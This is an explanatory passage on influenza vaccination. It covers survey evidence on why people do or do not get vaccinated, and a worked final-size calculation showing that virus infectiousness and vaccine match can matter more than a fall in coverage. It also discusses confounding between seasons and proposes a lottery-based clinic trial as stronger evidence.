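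A free vaccine helps uptake if people know about it. *Analysis of influenza vaccination status and health information sources* surveyed 2,531 middle-aged and older people with several chronic diseases in Zhejiang, China. Of those who had been vaccinated, 70% cited the local free-vaccination policy as a reason and 44% cited a doctor's recommendation. Among the unvaccinated, 22% had never heard of the influenza vaccine. Vaccination games don't describe this 22% well, because these people never chose whether to be vaccinated.

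All of these surveys rely on the reasons people give, which may differ from what would change their behaviour. "I had no time" is an easy reason to give, and someone who gives it might still decline the vaccine if a nurse came to their office. Those who took a free vaccine might also have paid for it.

### Why a bad season with low coverage proves little

A fall in vaccination coverage may not be the main reason for a large influenza epidemic that follows it. American adult coverage dropped from 43% to 37% in the severe 2017–18 season. A drop of this size would make an epidemic larger, but other changes that often happen between seasons can affect its size as much or more. The table uses the final-size relation with R0 = 1.6, the value in the model of competing strains, and a vaccine that fully protects 40% of those who take it. For simplicity, it leaves out immunity from earlier winters,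 so the epidemics are larger than real ones.

| Season | Share of the population infected |
|---|---|
| Coverage 43% | 37% |
| Coverage falls to 37% | 41% |
| Coverage 43%, but R0 is 1.7 | 43% |
| Coverage 43%, but the vaccine protects only 25% of those who take it | 48% |

A slightly more infectious virus adds more cases than the fall in coverage does, and a poorly matched vaccine adds even more. Someone who knew only the coverage and the number of cases could not tell which of these had happened.

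A mild winter can also cause both low vaccination coverage and a bad influenza season the following year, because people are less worried about influenza and fewer of them have recent immunity from infection.

Illness can also raise vaccination coverage. If an outbreak starts early and is widely reported, more people may get vaccinated that winter, and the season will have both high coverage and many cases. Comparing seasons could then make vaccination look useless or even harmful.

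More convincing evidence would come from places that have the same virus in the same winter but different coverage for reasons unrelated to influenza. For example, a health service that can open new free clinics in only half its towns could choose those towns by lottery. If the towns with clinics then had higher coverage and less influenza, including among unvaccinated people, vaccination would be the most likely cause of the difference in influenza.
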